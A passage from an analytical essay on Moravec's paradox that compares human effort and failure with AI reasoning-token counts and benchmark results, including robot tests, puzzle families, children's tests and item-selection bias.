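Forgetting can even make a positive correlation look negative. Suppose that, out of 100 tasks, 40 are easy for both people and machines, 40 are hard for both, 10 are easy only for people and 10 are easy only for machines. The correlation between difficulty for people and difficulty for machines is +0.6. If someone remembers all 20 tasks that are easy for only one group, but only two that are easy for both and two that are hard for both, the correlation among the remembered tasks is −0.67.

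A collection of striking examples therefore doesn't support the claim that whatever is hard for humans is easy for machines and vice versa, and the table's other two groups contradict it. Moravec's original claim is easier to defend because it didn't cover noughts and crosses or stock prices, and because the disagreements it described exist even if selective memory exaggerates them.

The evolutionary explanation can help show why a brain does better than a machine at some tasks, but it has trouble with tasks that are easy for both or hard for both. Animals have long needed to judge brightness to survive, so the skill should be hard to build, but a program can do it by averaging pixel values. Erdil's version of the explanation can account for this, because it assumes that evolution could find a much better design, and a simple average leaves little to improve. Predicting stock prices is a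 new skill with no obvious role in human evolution, so machines should have mastered it early. They have not, presumably because prices contain little information that any solver could use.

Researchers have since run partial tests. *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (2026) reported that people and AI tended to find the same items hard within each puzzle family. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) reported the same tendency on most of its longest computer tasks, and *CogToM* (2026) did so on most social-reasoning tasks. Each study also included tasks that were relatively easy for people and hard for AI.

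### Erdil's predictions and events up to late 2026

In December 2024, Erdil predicted that AI would be relatively early to automate software engineering, the abstract parts of mathematics and science, art that needs no physical skill, and much of high-level management. Jobs that depend on perception and dexterity, such as plumbing, car repair and surgery, would take longer.

Mathematics has gone as Erdil expected. In *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days* (2026), the blogger dynomight recalls language models as "toys" for serious mathematics in 2024 and writes that by October 2026 many people could hardly do without them. *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?* (Frank, 2026) reports that OpenAI's systems solved a long-standing problem about the equations of fluids in September 2026, and that the company released more than 300 other results soon after. *AI agents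 threaten the whole field of mathematics* (Mapping Ignorance, 2026) reports that by December, AI agents had made progress on hundreds of problems that had baffled mathematicians for decades.

Progress in software also fits this pattern. The best language models solved every Python problem in the study of obscure programming languages, and their code is now good enough to control robots. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested this with a simulated humanoid, giving models five practice attempts at each of ten tasks.

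The robots were much better at some tasks than others. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored perfectly at playing melodies on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting parts onto a cart. In 2019, Zador said that no machine could load a dishwasher. Seven years later, the models got only five dishes into the rack in 90 attempts, and none finished with any laundry in the washing machine. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode, although Moravec had placed locomotion among the hardest abilities for machines.

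Success rates on real robots are still low but rising quickly. They are better evidence than demonstration videos, which might show the one success in 100 attempts, as Newman's *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard* (2026) warns. In tests of 16 tasks on two-armed robots, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 41.2% of the time, compared with 19.6% for a model from two months earlier. It was also the first AI in these tests to tie a knot or unfold a T-shirt, according to 量子位's Chinese news report *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that on some of the hardest real-robot tasks, the best language model finishes one in ten, and each completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs $115.

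Image recognition fits Moravec's paradox less well. Seeing is among the oldest and most valuable skills, so on evolutionary grounds machines should have acquired it late. But they became good at recognising objects in photographs around 2012 and 2013, before they could hold a fluent conversation or do research in mathematics.

| Capability | When machines achieved it | Evolutionary age of the skill |
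|---|---|---|
| Multiplying ten-digit numbers | 1950s | New |
| Beating the world chess champion | 1997 | New |
| Recognising objects in photographs | About 2012–2013 | Old |
| Fluent conversation in text | 2022 | New |
| Solving many open problems in mathematics | 2026 | New |
| Loading a dishwasher reliably | Not by late 2026 | Old |

The table allows eight comparisons between a new skill and an old one, and the new skill came first in six. In the other two, object recognition came before conversation and before research mathematics. This count depends heavily on the choice of rows. "Mathematics" could mean multiplication in the 1950s or open problems in 2026, and "vision" could mean following a white line, which Moravec says a 1 MIPS computer could do.

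Erdil could explain the exceptions, because under the theory AI should also master tasks with plentiful training data early, and the internet supplies plenty of photographs. But evolution and data can together explain almost any order of arrival unless someone decides beforehand how much weight to give each. Erdil also made the predictions long after the breakthrough in object recognition, when chatbots were already fluent and robots still clumsy. The main successful prediction since then concerns mathematics, which went from a weakness of language models to a strength within two years.

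Moravec's own forecast had a similar exception. He had put social interaction on the peaks, beside hand-eye coordination, but chatbots became convincing in conversation well before robots could do the laundry. In an interview covered by 虎嗅's *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026), he said that AI was broadly on the course he had predicted, but that he had not expected neural networks to reach the level of the Turing test so quickly. (In this test, a machine has to pass for a person in conversation.)

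Other theories also predict that AI would be able to do mathematics before it could wash dishes. Narayanan suggests that AI does well at tasks that give quick and accurate feedback, such as chess, and badly at tasks that don't, such as legal argument. A computer can check many mathematical proofs, so AI's success in mathematics fits both this theory and Erdil's. That success fits less well with Narayanan's judgement, also from 2026, that AI reasoning able to replace human experts in open-ended domains such as scientific research was "still very much unsolved".

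The models can prove theorems but can't load a dishwasher. This doesn't necessarily refute Narayanan's suggestion that reasoning depends on older skills, because the models learned from the writing of people who had those skills and may have absorbed some of the necessary common sense from it. A system that learned mathematics without any human text would be a better test.

### What an arrival date measures

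The date when a capability arrives depends on how much work it needs and on how much work people put in. In the simplest case,

years until arrival = work needed / work done per year

The order in which AI capabilities arrived can differ from the order of how hard they were to build, because some received more work each year than others. Suppose chess needs 100 units of work and gets 20 a year, while folding laundry needs 50 units and gets 5 a year. Chess arrives after 5 years and laundry after 10, although laundry needed half as much work.

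Chess did get unusual computing resources. Moravec explains that IBM and other computer companies gave chess programmers time on their best machines because the game was prestigious. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, had specialised chips equivalent to about 3 million MIPS. An ordinary AI program in 1998 had about 500 MIPS, or one six-thousandth as much.

According to Narayanan, researchers had worked out most of the ideas behind object recognition by the 1980s, but they needed powerful graphics chips, which they only began to use for AI shortly before the breakthrough. Much of the delay therefore reflects the history of computer chips more than the difficulty of recognising objects.

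Robots have had little data to learn from. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) points out that nobody posts detailed instructions for moving an arm to clean a greasy pan. The company, which makes AI for robots, took a model already trained on a wide range of robot data and trained it further on household tasks such as using a key and making a peanut butter sandwich, with under nine hours of extra data for most of them. The model succeeded 52% of the time on average, while a model without the earlier robot training never succeeded. Physical Intelligence therefore attributes the paradox largely to a shortage of data.

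Figure, a maker of humanoid robots, provides a stronger test of this idea. It planned to spend a billion dollars in a year on recordings of people doing chores. Koetsier (2026) reports in *Figure’s Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump* that adding data of this kind raised the success rate of Figure's robot at chores from 9% to 56% in 30 homes where it had never trained. The robot and its AI architecture stayed the same, so the design did not cause the improvement.

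The ability to do chores may also have come late partly because the leading laboratories had been working on other things. Across 21 language models, Playground found a rank correlation of 0.81 between skill at coding and skill at controlling robots. But the newest leaders, GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, were much better with robots than their coding scores predicted. Playground believes that their developers have started to train them specifically for robots, though its data can't confirm this.

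To infer how hard a capability was to build from when it arrived, a researcher would have to estimate and adjust for the money, data and attention it received. Figure's experiment did something like this for data, but only for one robot and one kind of work. No such experiment covers mathematics, vision and dishwashing together, and AI succeeded or failed at each with very different resources.

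## Whether people and reasoning models work hardest on the same problems

Funding and research fashions can delay a capability by years, but they have little effect on how long someone spends on a given problem. To compare effort on individual problems, a researcher gives people and a reasoning model the same set, times the people, and counts the reasoning tokens the model writes before each answer. If people and the model find the same problems hard, the model should write the most tokens on the problems that take people longest.

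Researchers usually take the logarithm of both measures before correlating them, so going from 5 seconds to 10 counts as much as going from 50 to 100. A model that wrote 100 tokens for every second a person spent would have a correlation of 1 with that person, and so would a model that wrote 1,000. The correlation therefore depends on how each system divides its effort among problems and is unaffected by the total.

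The time people spend on a problem is a fairly good guide to how hard they find it. *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving* (2026) tested people on 75 puzzles made of coloured grids and scored each puzzle's difficulty by how many attempts people needed. People spent longer studying the examples before starting on the harder puzzles (r = 0.69).

### Seven tasks with close agreement

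The best-known study is *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2025), which compared people with DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, on seven tasks. The sizes below come from two later studies that reused the data, *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) and *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Han-yu Wang, 2026).

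| Task | Problems | Human data |
|---|---|---|
| Sums written in digits | 84 | 60 people for both kinds of sum |
| Sums written in words | 84 | (same people) |
| Syllogisms (does a conclusion follow from two premises?) | 32 | 24 people |
| Judging whether statements are consistent | 20 | 84 people |
| Relational reasoning (if A is taller than B, and B than C…) | 84 | 310 people |
| Intuitive judgements about short everyday stories | 144 | 58 people |
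| ARC puzzles (infer a rule from pairs of coloured grids and apply it) | 400 | 4,091 attempts |

Within a task, the number of tokens R1 used and the time people took had an average correlation of 0.57, so token counts accounted for roughly a third of the variation in people's times.

Across tasks, the average number of tokens models used and the average time people took correlated at 0.97. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, sums were the least demanding for both people and models, and ARC puzzles were the most demanding. Evelina Fedorenko, who led the research, called the convergence "really quite striking", because developers don't try to make their models solve problems as people do.

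The figure of 0.97 depends on only seven averages, and the tasks at the two ends have a large influence on it. In this invented example, the numbers are average efforts on a logarithmic scale:

| Task | A | B | C | D | E | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1 | 1.5 | 4 | 4.5 | 5 | 5.5 | 9 |
| Model | 1 | 1.5 | 5.5 | 5 | 4.5 | 4 | 9 |

The model reverses the human order of the four middle tasks, but the correlation is still 0.94. A few very easy tasks and one very hard one can produce a high correlation almost by themselves. The rank correlation, which gives these extremes less weight, is 0.64.

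ARC puzzles can't be the whole explanation, because Hu and Wang left them out and still found correlations of about 0.89 across the other six tasks. They tested GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, two openly available reasoning models from OpenAI. But two of the six tasks used the same kind of sum, written in digits in one and in words in the other, so easy tasks still had extra weight in the correlations.

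### Five puzzle families and a reversal

A newer paper, *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (2026), found the opposite across task families. Wang, Insulla and Montanari gave people and three AI models puzzles with several correct answers each, mainly to see which they would choose. They also compared people's response times with the models' reasoning tokens on the 100 main puzzles, 20 from each of five families.

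This comparison uses the 104 of the study's 521 participants who attempted the main puzzles. Each attempted all 100, with two minutes per puzzle, and they got 90.5% right. The models saw the same puzzles as images and answered each one 100 times. Using only correct answers, the researchers took the median time for people and the median number of tokens for models, then correlated each model's medians with people's within each family.

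| Family | Task | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Make 24 from four given numbers | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.15 |
| Maze | Find a shortest path to the goal | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Rooks | Place tokens so that no two share a row or column | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Minesweeper | Find a cell that must be safe, or must hide a mine | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Sudoku | Find a cell where a given digit may go | 0.17 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
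| Average | | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.62 |

Within families, the models agreed with one another about as well as they agreed with people, with average correlations from 0.60 to 0.72. So on average, timing people would predict which puzzles in a family a model finds hardest about as well as testing another model would. For mazes, another model would be a better predictor, since the models' correlations with one another were 0.76 to 0.87. The two low figures in the table may be partly due to chance, because each family had only 20 puzzles. For example, the 95% interval for the correlation between GPT and people on Sudoku runs from −0.32 to 0.58.

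Across all 100 puzzles, the correlations between people and the models were negative, from −0.51 to −0.32, but the models agreed closely with one another, with correlations of 0.76 to 0.88. Arithmetic was the hardest type of puzzle for people, but every model used the fewest tokens on it. The models used the most tokens on mazes, which were easier than average for people. Minesweeper was also easier than average for people, but harder than average for GPT and Claude.

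This is the same kind of reversal as in the six-item example of mazes and sums, and a simple formula shows how it arises. Suppose that a share s of the variation in effort is between families, for both people and the model. The overall correlation is then

r = s × r_between + (1 − s) × r_within

where r_between is the correlation between the family averages and r_within is the correlation after subtracting each family's average. If r_within is 0.6, r_between is −0.7 and s is 0.8, then r = −0.56 + 0.12 = −0.44, close to what the study found. With the same two correlations and s at 0.5, r would be −0.05. The overall figure therefore depends on how much the families differ in difficulty, as well as on how well people and the model agree.

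If a faithful emulation of a human brain existed, it would, by definition, take longer over the arithmetic puzzles than the mazes, so its ranking of these problem families by difficulty should be closer to the human participants' than to any of the three models'. The models' agreement with one another is weaker evidence about non-brain designs in general, because all three are language models with similar training.

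### Why the two studies disagree

"Arithmetic" meant very different things in the two studies. De Varda and colleagues used additions and subtractions of two or three numbers, each with one or two digits. Anyone who knows the method can work straight through them. Wang, Insulla and Montanari asked for an expression that combines given numbers to make 24, such as (3 − 2) × 4 × 6 for the numbers 2, 3, 4 and 6.

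Finding such an expression requires a search. Four different numbers can be put in 24 orders, with 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 choices of operations between them and 5 ways to place the brackets. That makes 7,680 possible expressions. Many are equivalent, and people can rule out others at a glance, but they still have to try several combinations and remember which ones failed.

Changing the arithmetic problems from sums to searches moved arithmetic from the easiest family for people to the hardest. Arithmetic took the models the least effort in both studies, although the studies used different models. One explanation, based on the cost model, is that each arithmetic step takes a language model so little effort that it can try many combinations. Making 24 from four numbers is also a popular game, so the models' training data may have included many solutions. The study didn't test either explanation.

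De Varda and colleagues used no task like the mazes. ARC puzzles also use grids, but people find them hard too. The mazes had at most 64 cells, and people can often see much of the route at once. A model has to identify the walls in an image, then find a path of 8 to 13 moves and list every move in order. The high token counts might come from reading the image, finding the route, or both. Giving the models the same mazes as text would help separate these explanations.

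The choice of families can therefore determine the result. Suppose people and a model ranked four families from the two studies like this:

| Family | Rank for people | Rank for the model |
|---|---|---|
| Simple sums | 1 | 1 |
| Mazes | 2 | 3 |
| Making 24 | 3 | 2 |
| ARC puzzles | 4 | 4 |

The measured agreement between people and the model depends on which tasks a study includes. Simple sums and ARC puzzles alone would give perfect agreement, mazes and making 24 alone would give perfect disagreement, and all four together would give a rank correlation of 0.8. None of these figures is the true correlation for reasoning in general, because there is no agreed list of task families to sample from. Narayanan's objection to Moravec's paradox, that people choose which tasks to compare, applies here too.

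Instructions may also have contributed to the difference. Wang, Insulla and Montanari ran the models at their low-effort setting and told them to give the first correct answer that came to mind. This could have shortened the models' reasoning more in some families than in others.

In the GPT-OSS models, effort settings seem to make little difference to the ordering. Hu and Wang ran both models at low, medium and high effort on six of the original tasks. The correlation across tasks was 0.893, 0.887 and 0.892 respectively, and the average agreement within tasks barely changed either. But this was a weak test, because the setting only modestly changed how much the models wrote, and on sums it changed almost nothing.

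### Longer questions and harder questions

People take longer to read a longer question, and a model may write more about it because there is more to discuss. Their efforts can therefore correlate even if different questions are hard for each. If question length correlates at 0.67 with people's times and at 0.40 with a model's token counts, and times and token counts are related only through length, they will correlate at 0.67 × 0.40, or about 0.27.

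*Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026) used partial correlations to remove the effect of length, comparing only the variation in effort that length does not predict. This mattered because length correlated at 0.67 with people's times in the experiment.

Abductive reasoning means finding the best explanation for something. In one of Arthur's 160 problems, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and later "they had to make it seem like part of the act". Participants chose between two explanations: Alec jumped up in front of everyone, or Alec's phone rang during a performance. The ringing phone is the better explanation. Each of the 120 participants answered 40 of the problems.

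Arthur chose this task because its difficulty is hard to guess from its form. A syllogism with the words "some" and "not" is usually harder than one with only "all", and a model could learn to write more when those words appear. The two explanations of Alec's day give no such clue. This is a good reason to use such problems, although their wording may still contain subtler clues.

After controlling for length, all seven reasoning models still had positive correlations with people, from 0.23 for Qwen3-32B to 0.55 for GPT-OSS-120B. The correlation was 0.33 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.20 for DeepSeek-V3, its non-reasoning counterpart. With only 160 problems, that gap could easily be due to chance.

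Some of the remaining disagreement is noise from running each model only once. When Arthur ran GPT-OSS-20B 25 times on each problem, with some randomness in its choice of words, and averaged the token counts, its correlation with people rose from 0.41 to 0.55. Qwen3-32B's rose from 0.23 to 0.32.

Content moderation is another task without an obvious formal structure. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* found that people and reasoning models spent more effort on harder moderation dilemmas. It cautions that this correlation does not establish that the two use the same algorithm.

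### Giving up and carrying on

Time and tokens are less reliable measures of difficulty when people or models fail, because failure can be quick or slow. Suppose 90% of people solve puzzle A, taking 60 seconds each, and 20% solve puzzle B, taking 120 seconds each. Everyone who fails gives up after 30 seconds. The average time is then 57 seconds for A and 48 for B, so B looks easier even though far fewer people solve it.

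Han-yu Wang compared successful and failed attempts at the same ARC puzzle, so that differences in puzzle difficulty would not affect the result. People spent about 27% longer on successful attempts than on failed ones, while reasoning models wrote about 26% more when they failed.

Some people who failed apparently gave up early, while others worked hard and still got the puzzle wrong. People typically made 16 changes to the grid in the fastest quarter of failed attempts, compared with 79 in the slowest quarter. Models' failed answers contained more hedging phrases, such as "wait" and "let me reconsider", than their successful answers, even those of similar length.

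The intuitive judgements showed the same contrast between people and models, although the human side was not statistically significant. Relational reasoning did not show it clearly. When Han-yu Wang analysed people and models separately on that task, successful attempts were longer for both, but each model made only five to eight errors. *How AI agents search*, a study of AI systems that search for information, found that most also had longer records of their work when they were wrong, though the differences were generally small.

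One explanation is that people and models value further work differently. In the theory of rational metareasoning, a thinker should stop once another step probably isn't worth the time and effort. A person who sees no promising next move may therefore stop, but training may have taught a model to keep writing even when another step is unlikely to help. Han-yu Wang notes that the model might also expect more progress than a person does, and the data fit both explanations.

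People and models agreed only weakly on which ARC puzzles took the most work, with rank correlations of 0.16 to 0.30 for five reasoning models. Failures may help explain this. DeepSeek-R1 failed 237 of the 298 puzzles for which its answer could be scored, so its token counts mostly measured how long it continued without success. On average, ARC took more work than any other task for both people and models, but that is little evidence that they found the same ARC puzzles hard.

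Wang, Insulla and Montanari avoided much of this problem by using only correct answers. The reversal they found between arithmetic and mazes therefore can't be due to people giving up quickly on mazes.

### Whether tokens measure effort

Within one model, the number of tokens is a reasonable measure of computation because the network does roughly the same amount of arithmetic for each token it writes. The same number of tokens can require far more computation in a large model than in a small one, but this doesn't affect a correlation calculated separately for each model.

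The main dispute is whether the model needs the tokens. Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, argue that if token counts reflect real work on a problem, shortening the reasoning should lower accuracy. They varied how much GPT-OSS-120B wrote on six of the original tasks, and in one condition removed its written reasoning. Accuracy hardly changed on five of the six tasks.

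They also found that the model wrote roughly the same amount when adding one-digit numbers as when adding two-digit numbers, although people took longer with two-digit numbers. This comparison used only 12 problems. Hu and Wang used the full set of problems and compared easier ones with harder ones in four ways: addition versus subtraction, no carrying versus carrying, two numbers versus three, and one-digit versus two-digit numbers. The models wrote more for the harder problems in 47 of 48 comparisons.

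Some finer details matched too. Carrying slowed people down significantly when the sums were in digits but not when they were in words. GPT-OSS-120B also wrote significantly more for carrying when the sums were in digits. A general habit of writing a lot does not easily explain this, though the smaller model reproduced it less well.

Part of this disagreement disappears if we separate the effort a system uses from the effort a problem requires. A person who checks an easy sum three times takes longer than necessary, and their response time includes the extra checks. Running cost, as defined here, is the effort a system uses. The correlations are therefore evidence that people and reasoning models rank problems similarly by running cost, even if the model could have answered without writing anything. They are much weaker evidence that the problems ranked higher require more work from both.

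Vankov and colleagues suggest that the correlation comes from training. Developers train reasoning models on data in which harder problems come with longer worked examples, so a model might simply learn how long an answer to each kind of problem should be. Since people wrote or selected much of this material, the model could then reproduce people's ordering of problems by difficulty.

Imitating examples of reasoning, including their length, doesn't seem to be enough to produce the agreement with people. Hu and Wang cite earlier research in which developers trained "student" models to imitate the written reasoning of stronger models. The students' average correlation with human times was 0.34, compared with 0.64 for their teachers. The teachers had learned through reinforcement, with rewards for correct answers, which suggests that such training contributes something that imitation does not.

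Training can still change how a model distributes its effort. The Decoder's *AI reasoning models think harder on easy problems than hard ones* describes research on models whose effort did not increase sensibly with difficulty. When a small model was trained further on examples in which thinking times added up properly, its deviation from that pattern fell by 40.5%.

Response times include reading the question, deciding and pressing a key, as well as reasoning. They also don't measure how much the brain does at once. Millions of neurons in the visual system work in parallel during one second of looking at a maze. Reasoning token counts similarly leave out the processing a model does on the maze image before it starts to write. Both measures mostly capture how long the step-by-step part of the work lasts, so neither can show whether a brain or a language model does more total computation on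 a maze.

Han-yu Wang proposes an experiment that would measure required effort more directly. A researcher would assign the same model and problem to different token limits at random, then estimate

p(correct | limit = b)

for each limit b. Problems could then be ranked by the smallest limit at which the model reaches, say, 80% accuracy, and researchers could rank them for people in the same way by setting time limits. The ranking might differ from the one based on ordinary token counts. If a model usually writes 2,000 tokens on one problem but needs only 200, and usually writes 1,800 on another but needs 1,500, it spends more effort on the first although the second requires more.

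## Whether people and AI systems fail at the same tasks

The time a system spends on a problem doesn't show whether it gets the answer right. A model can write thousands of reasoning tokens about a photograph and still be wrong, or get a difficult sum right with very few. How often a system fails usually matters more to its users than how long it takes. Researchers have compared the failure rates of people and AI on tests ranging from children's vocabulary to office tasks that take hours.

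### Children and vision-language models

*LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 in Colombia, Canada and Germany with 22 vision-language models, which take images as well as text. Psychologists had designed the tests for children, so nobody chose the questions because AI finds them hard. The six tasks were mathematics, vocabulary, sentence understanding, matrix reasoning (choosing the picture that completes a pattern), theory of mind (working out what characters in a story believe or feel) and mental rotation (telling a rotated shape from its mirror image).

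More able children got harder questions, so the researchers used item response theory to estimate how each child would have done on the questions they didn't get. They also gave most models each question at least ten times, with the answer options in different orders.

Tasks that were harder for children tended to be harder for the models too, and the more capable models matched children more closely. But even the three commercial models stayed significantly below the split-half ceiling. Those three did very well on vocabulary, while every model was near chance on mental rotation. Raw scores understate how hard mental rotation was for the models, because each question had only two options. A model could score 50% by guessing, and might score lower on a four-option task that it partly understood.

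Within tasks, the correlations were mostly positive but small. In mathematics, children struggled most with multiplication and fractions, while the models struggled most with counting objects in pictures. Children found flat shapes easier to rotate than solid ones. The models did better with solid shapes, but this means little because they were all close to guessing.

Tan and colleagues point out that specialised vision networks can be very good at mental rotation, so these vision-language models' failure can't be due to a limit on every design that is unlike a brain.

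### Accuracy and the order of difficulty

A model can be about as accurate as people and still find different questions hard. *Large Language Models Show Signs of Alignment with Human Neurocognition* (Pinier, Acuña Vargas and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 400 sequences that followed eight patterns, such as ABBACDDC. People saw the sequences as icons, and the models were given them as words. Both chose the missing last item from four options.

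The 25 people averaged 82.7%, and the three largest of the eight models scored between 75% and 82%. Llama-3.3-70B was one of these three, but its accuracies on the eight patterns correlated at only 0.42 with people's. Phi-4, a much smaller model, got 32% right, but its accuracies correlated at 0.78 with people's. This is possible because a correlation doesn't depend on the overall level, as with tokens and seconds.

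Phi-4's result is less impressive than it looks. Guessing would give 25%, and with only 50 sequences per pattern, each of its eight accuracies could easily be off by 13 points. If we treat the patterns as a random sample of possible patterns, the 95% interval runs from 0.17 to 0.96 for Phi-4 and from −0.40 to 0.87 for Llama, so the difference between them could be chance.

The same pattern, ABCDEEDC, was hardest for both people and the models. It has five different icons, more than any other pattern, so any solver has more to keep track of.

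The researchers also recorded participants' brain activity. Patterns that the models represented in similar ways tended to produce similar signals at the front of the brain, with an average correlation of 0.61. The two most accurate models did not match the brain recordings best overall.

### Exams and puzzles written for people

Existing exams supply many more items, and studies usually find weak to moderate agreement between people and models. *HUME* (2025) compared people and nine language models on 19 combinations of a text task and a language, and found an average rank correlation of 0.52. *RIDE* (2025) found a similarly strong relationship in competition mathematics, where fewer of the 35 models tended to solve the problems that people had rated as harder (a correlation of −0.52).

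Agreement is often lower for individual exam questions. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) used the probability that a model gave to the correct option, which is more informative than whether the model answered correctly. For the best models, this probability correlated with examinees' results at about 0.3 on one medical exam and 0.39 on another. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) found its highest correlations, 0.32 to 0.56, on a set of reading questions. On some history questions for American fourth-graders, the correlation was negative, so models tended to be more confident on questions that more pupils got wrong. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) found little or no positive correlation on most of its datasets, though not all of its measures of human difficulty were failure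 rates.

Some of this disagreement may come from differences in ability. *The Shared Word* (2026) grouped Dutch word puzzles by how many of three human answers to each were correct. Aya Expanse 32B, a fairly small model, solved 17.8% of the puzzles with no correct human answers and 46.8% of those with three, with the other two groups in between. GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles with no correct human answers. Three answers are also only a rough measure of difficulty, since if half of all people can solve a puzzle, three people will still all miss it one time in eight.

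### Long computer tasks

Most exam questions take minutes at most. *OSWorld 2.0* has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, such as filing an expense claim from receipts scattered across emails and a bank account. The researchers grouped the tasks by how long they take people, and called a task hard for agents if five AI models averaged a score below 0.3 on it. (Agents get partial credit for finishing some of the steps.)

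Tasks that take people longer were more often hard for agents: 76.3% of those over two hours, 57.4% of those between 30 minutes and two hours, and 44.4% of those under 30 minutes. But only 11.1% of the tasks under 30 minutes were easy for agents, where "easy" means an average score above 0.7.

With 108 tasks in total, these percentages are possible only if 38 tasks were long, 61 medium and 9 short, so the 11.1% is probably one task out of nine. Those counts imply that 68 tasks, or 63%, were hard for agents. Knowing that a task is long for people therefore raises the chance that it is hard for agents only from 63% to 76%.

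The comparison also mixes two kinds of difficulty, ranking tasks by how long they take people but by how often agents fail at them. People could still often get a short task wrong. Agents did tend to take more steps on tasks that take people longer, which fits the agreement between people's response times and the number of reasoning tokens models use.

Some short tasks were hard because of how the agent was connected to the computer. In one, an advertisement drifted across a booking website. A person would close it, but an agent receives a screenshot, thinks about it, and clicks where the close button used to be. A faithful brain emulation running at a tenth of human speed would probably miss the button too. Running slowly makes a task harder when the situation changes before the emulation can act, but it doesn't change which puzzles the emulation finds hard.

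### Tests of what people find easy

Two tests from late 2026 focus on tasks most people can do. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 elementary prompts, such as counting the mugs in a picture with no steam rising from them. The prompts come in groups of four close variants, and 18 models answered each prompt six times.

The top five models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. The researchers then estimated how often a model would answer all four variants correctly four times each, which takes 16 correct answers in a row. On this measure the top five averaged 85.8%.

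The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, answered 97.8% of prompts correctly on a single try. If its mistakes had fallen at random, it would have been correct 16 times in a row only 0.978¹⁶ = 70% of the time, but it was 92.4% of the time. Its mistakes must have been concentrated in a few prompts that it kept getting wrong. Different models also often failed the same prompt. In one group of spatial prompts, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, and they made few mistakes on the other three variants.

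Visual perception errors made up 73% of the models' wrong answers, mostly miscounted objects and misjudged positions or directions. People showed the opposite pattern on the 315 candidate prompts, with their highest accuracy on vision (84%) and their lowest on mathematics and rule-following (76%). Across 19 narrower categories, the rank correlation between people and models was −0.64. Logical deduction was the hardest category for people, but models almost always got it right.

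*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested what people infer from a scene at a glance, using 288 images and 234 short videos. Twenty people got 93.1% right. The best of 25 models, GPT-6 Astra, got 53.6%, and most models scored below 40% even though they wrote about 4,000 reasoning tokens per question on average. Elorian, one of the companies behind the test, gives an example in its announcement, *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026). A striped flag shows that the wind is blowing towards the camera, but GPT-6 Astra and two other leading models answered on all three attempts that it was blowing from right to left.

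In 53% of the failures, models misperceived something visible, and in 41% they failed to infer something that the picture only implied. Only 5% came from faulty logic. Letting models zoom in and re-examine the images helped, but the best score with these tools was only 59.3%, on a subset of the tasks.

People found the two tests about equally easy, scoring 93.1% on *Humanity's Sixth Sense* and 90.8% on the *First Exam* prompts they tried. GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6% on *Humanity's Sixth Sense* and 96.8% on *First Exam*. The fact that people find a task easy is therefore a poor guide to how often this model will fail it.

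A large gap in accuracy is not the same as a different ordering, though. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* has four domains:

| Domain | People | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened before or comes next | 97.0% | 58.2% | 44.0% |
| Physical and spatial logic | 94.9% | 53.6% | 44.9% |
| Abstract and contextual inference | 89.2% | 55.6% | 55.6% |
| Social understanding | 89.1% | 46.1% | 34.8% |

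GPT-6 Astra scores about 40 points below people, but its scores across the four domains have a rank correlation of 0.8 with theirs. Claude Opus 5.5's scores have a rank correlation of 0.2 with people's. With only four domains, this is weak evidence, since a random ordering would reach 0.8 or more one time in six.

### How the choice of items affects the result

*Humanity's First Exam* tried each candidate prompt four times on each of five AI models and dropped any prompt that every model got right every time. It also required that a failure look absurd, and later removed prompts that fewer than three out of four people could solve. The remaining prompts were mostly easy for people and hard for at least some AI, so the test was bound to show some disagreement.

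Even two equally good test-takers will seem very different on a test built this way. Suppose Ann and Ben each get 80% of 1,000 questions right, and their mistakes are unrelated. If we keep only the 200 questions Ann got wrong, she scores 0% and Ben scores about 80%. This gap will disappear on a retake if Ann's mistakes were careless slips, but it will remain if they came from lasting blind spots, even though she and Ben are equally good overall.

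Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, found this effect in language models. They filtered test sets using 18 models, one at a time. Filtering generally lowered scores, most of all for the model used as the filter, and the choice of filter could change how the models ranked. Filtering also kept too many questions on which human annotators disagreed.

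This bias is probably milder in *Humanity's First Exam*, because 16 of the 18 models came out after prompt collection ended. But new models share much of their data and training methods with older ones, so they probably fail at some of the same tasks.

Selecting prompts that models fail could also have produced part of the −0.64 correlation. Suppose models can reliably solve deductions of up to ten steps but miscount when there are more than five objects. An author who needs prompts that models fail would have to write eleven-step deductions, but could test counting with a picture of six mugs. People would find the deductions much harder than the counting, and the test would show a reversal. If the test used three-step deductions and pictures of 60 mugs, people and models might both do worse at counting.

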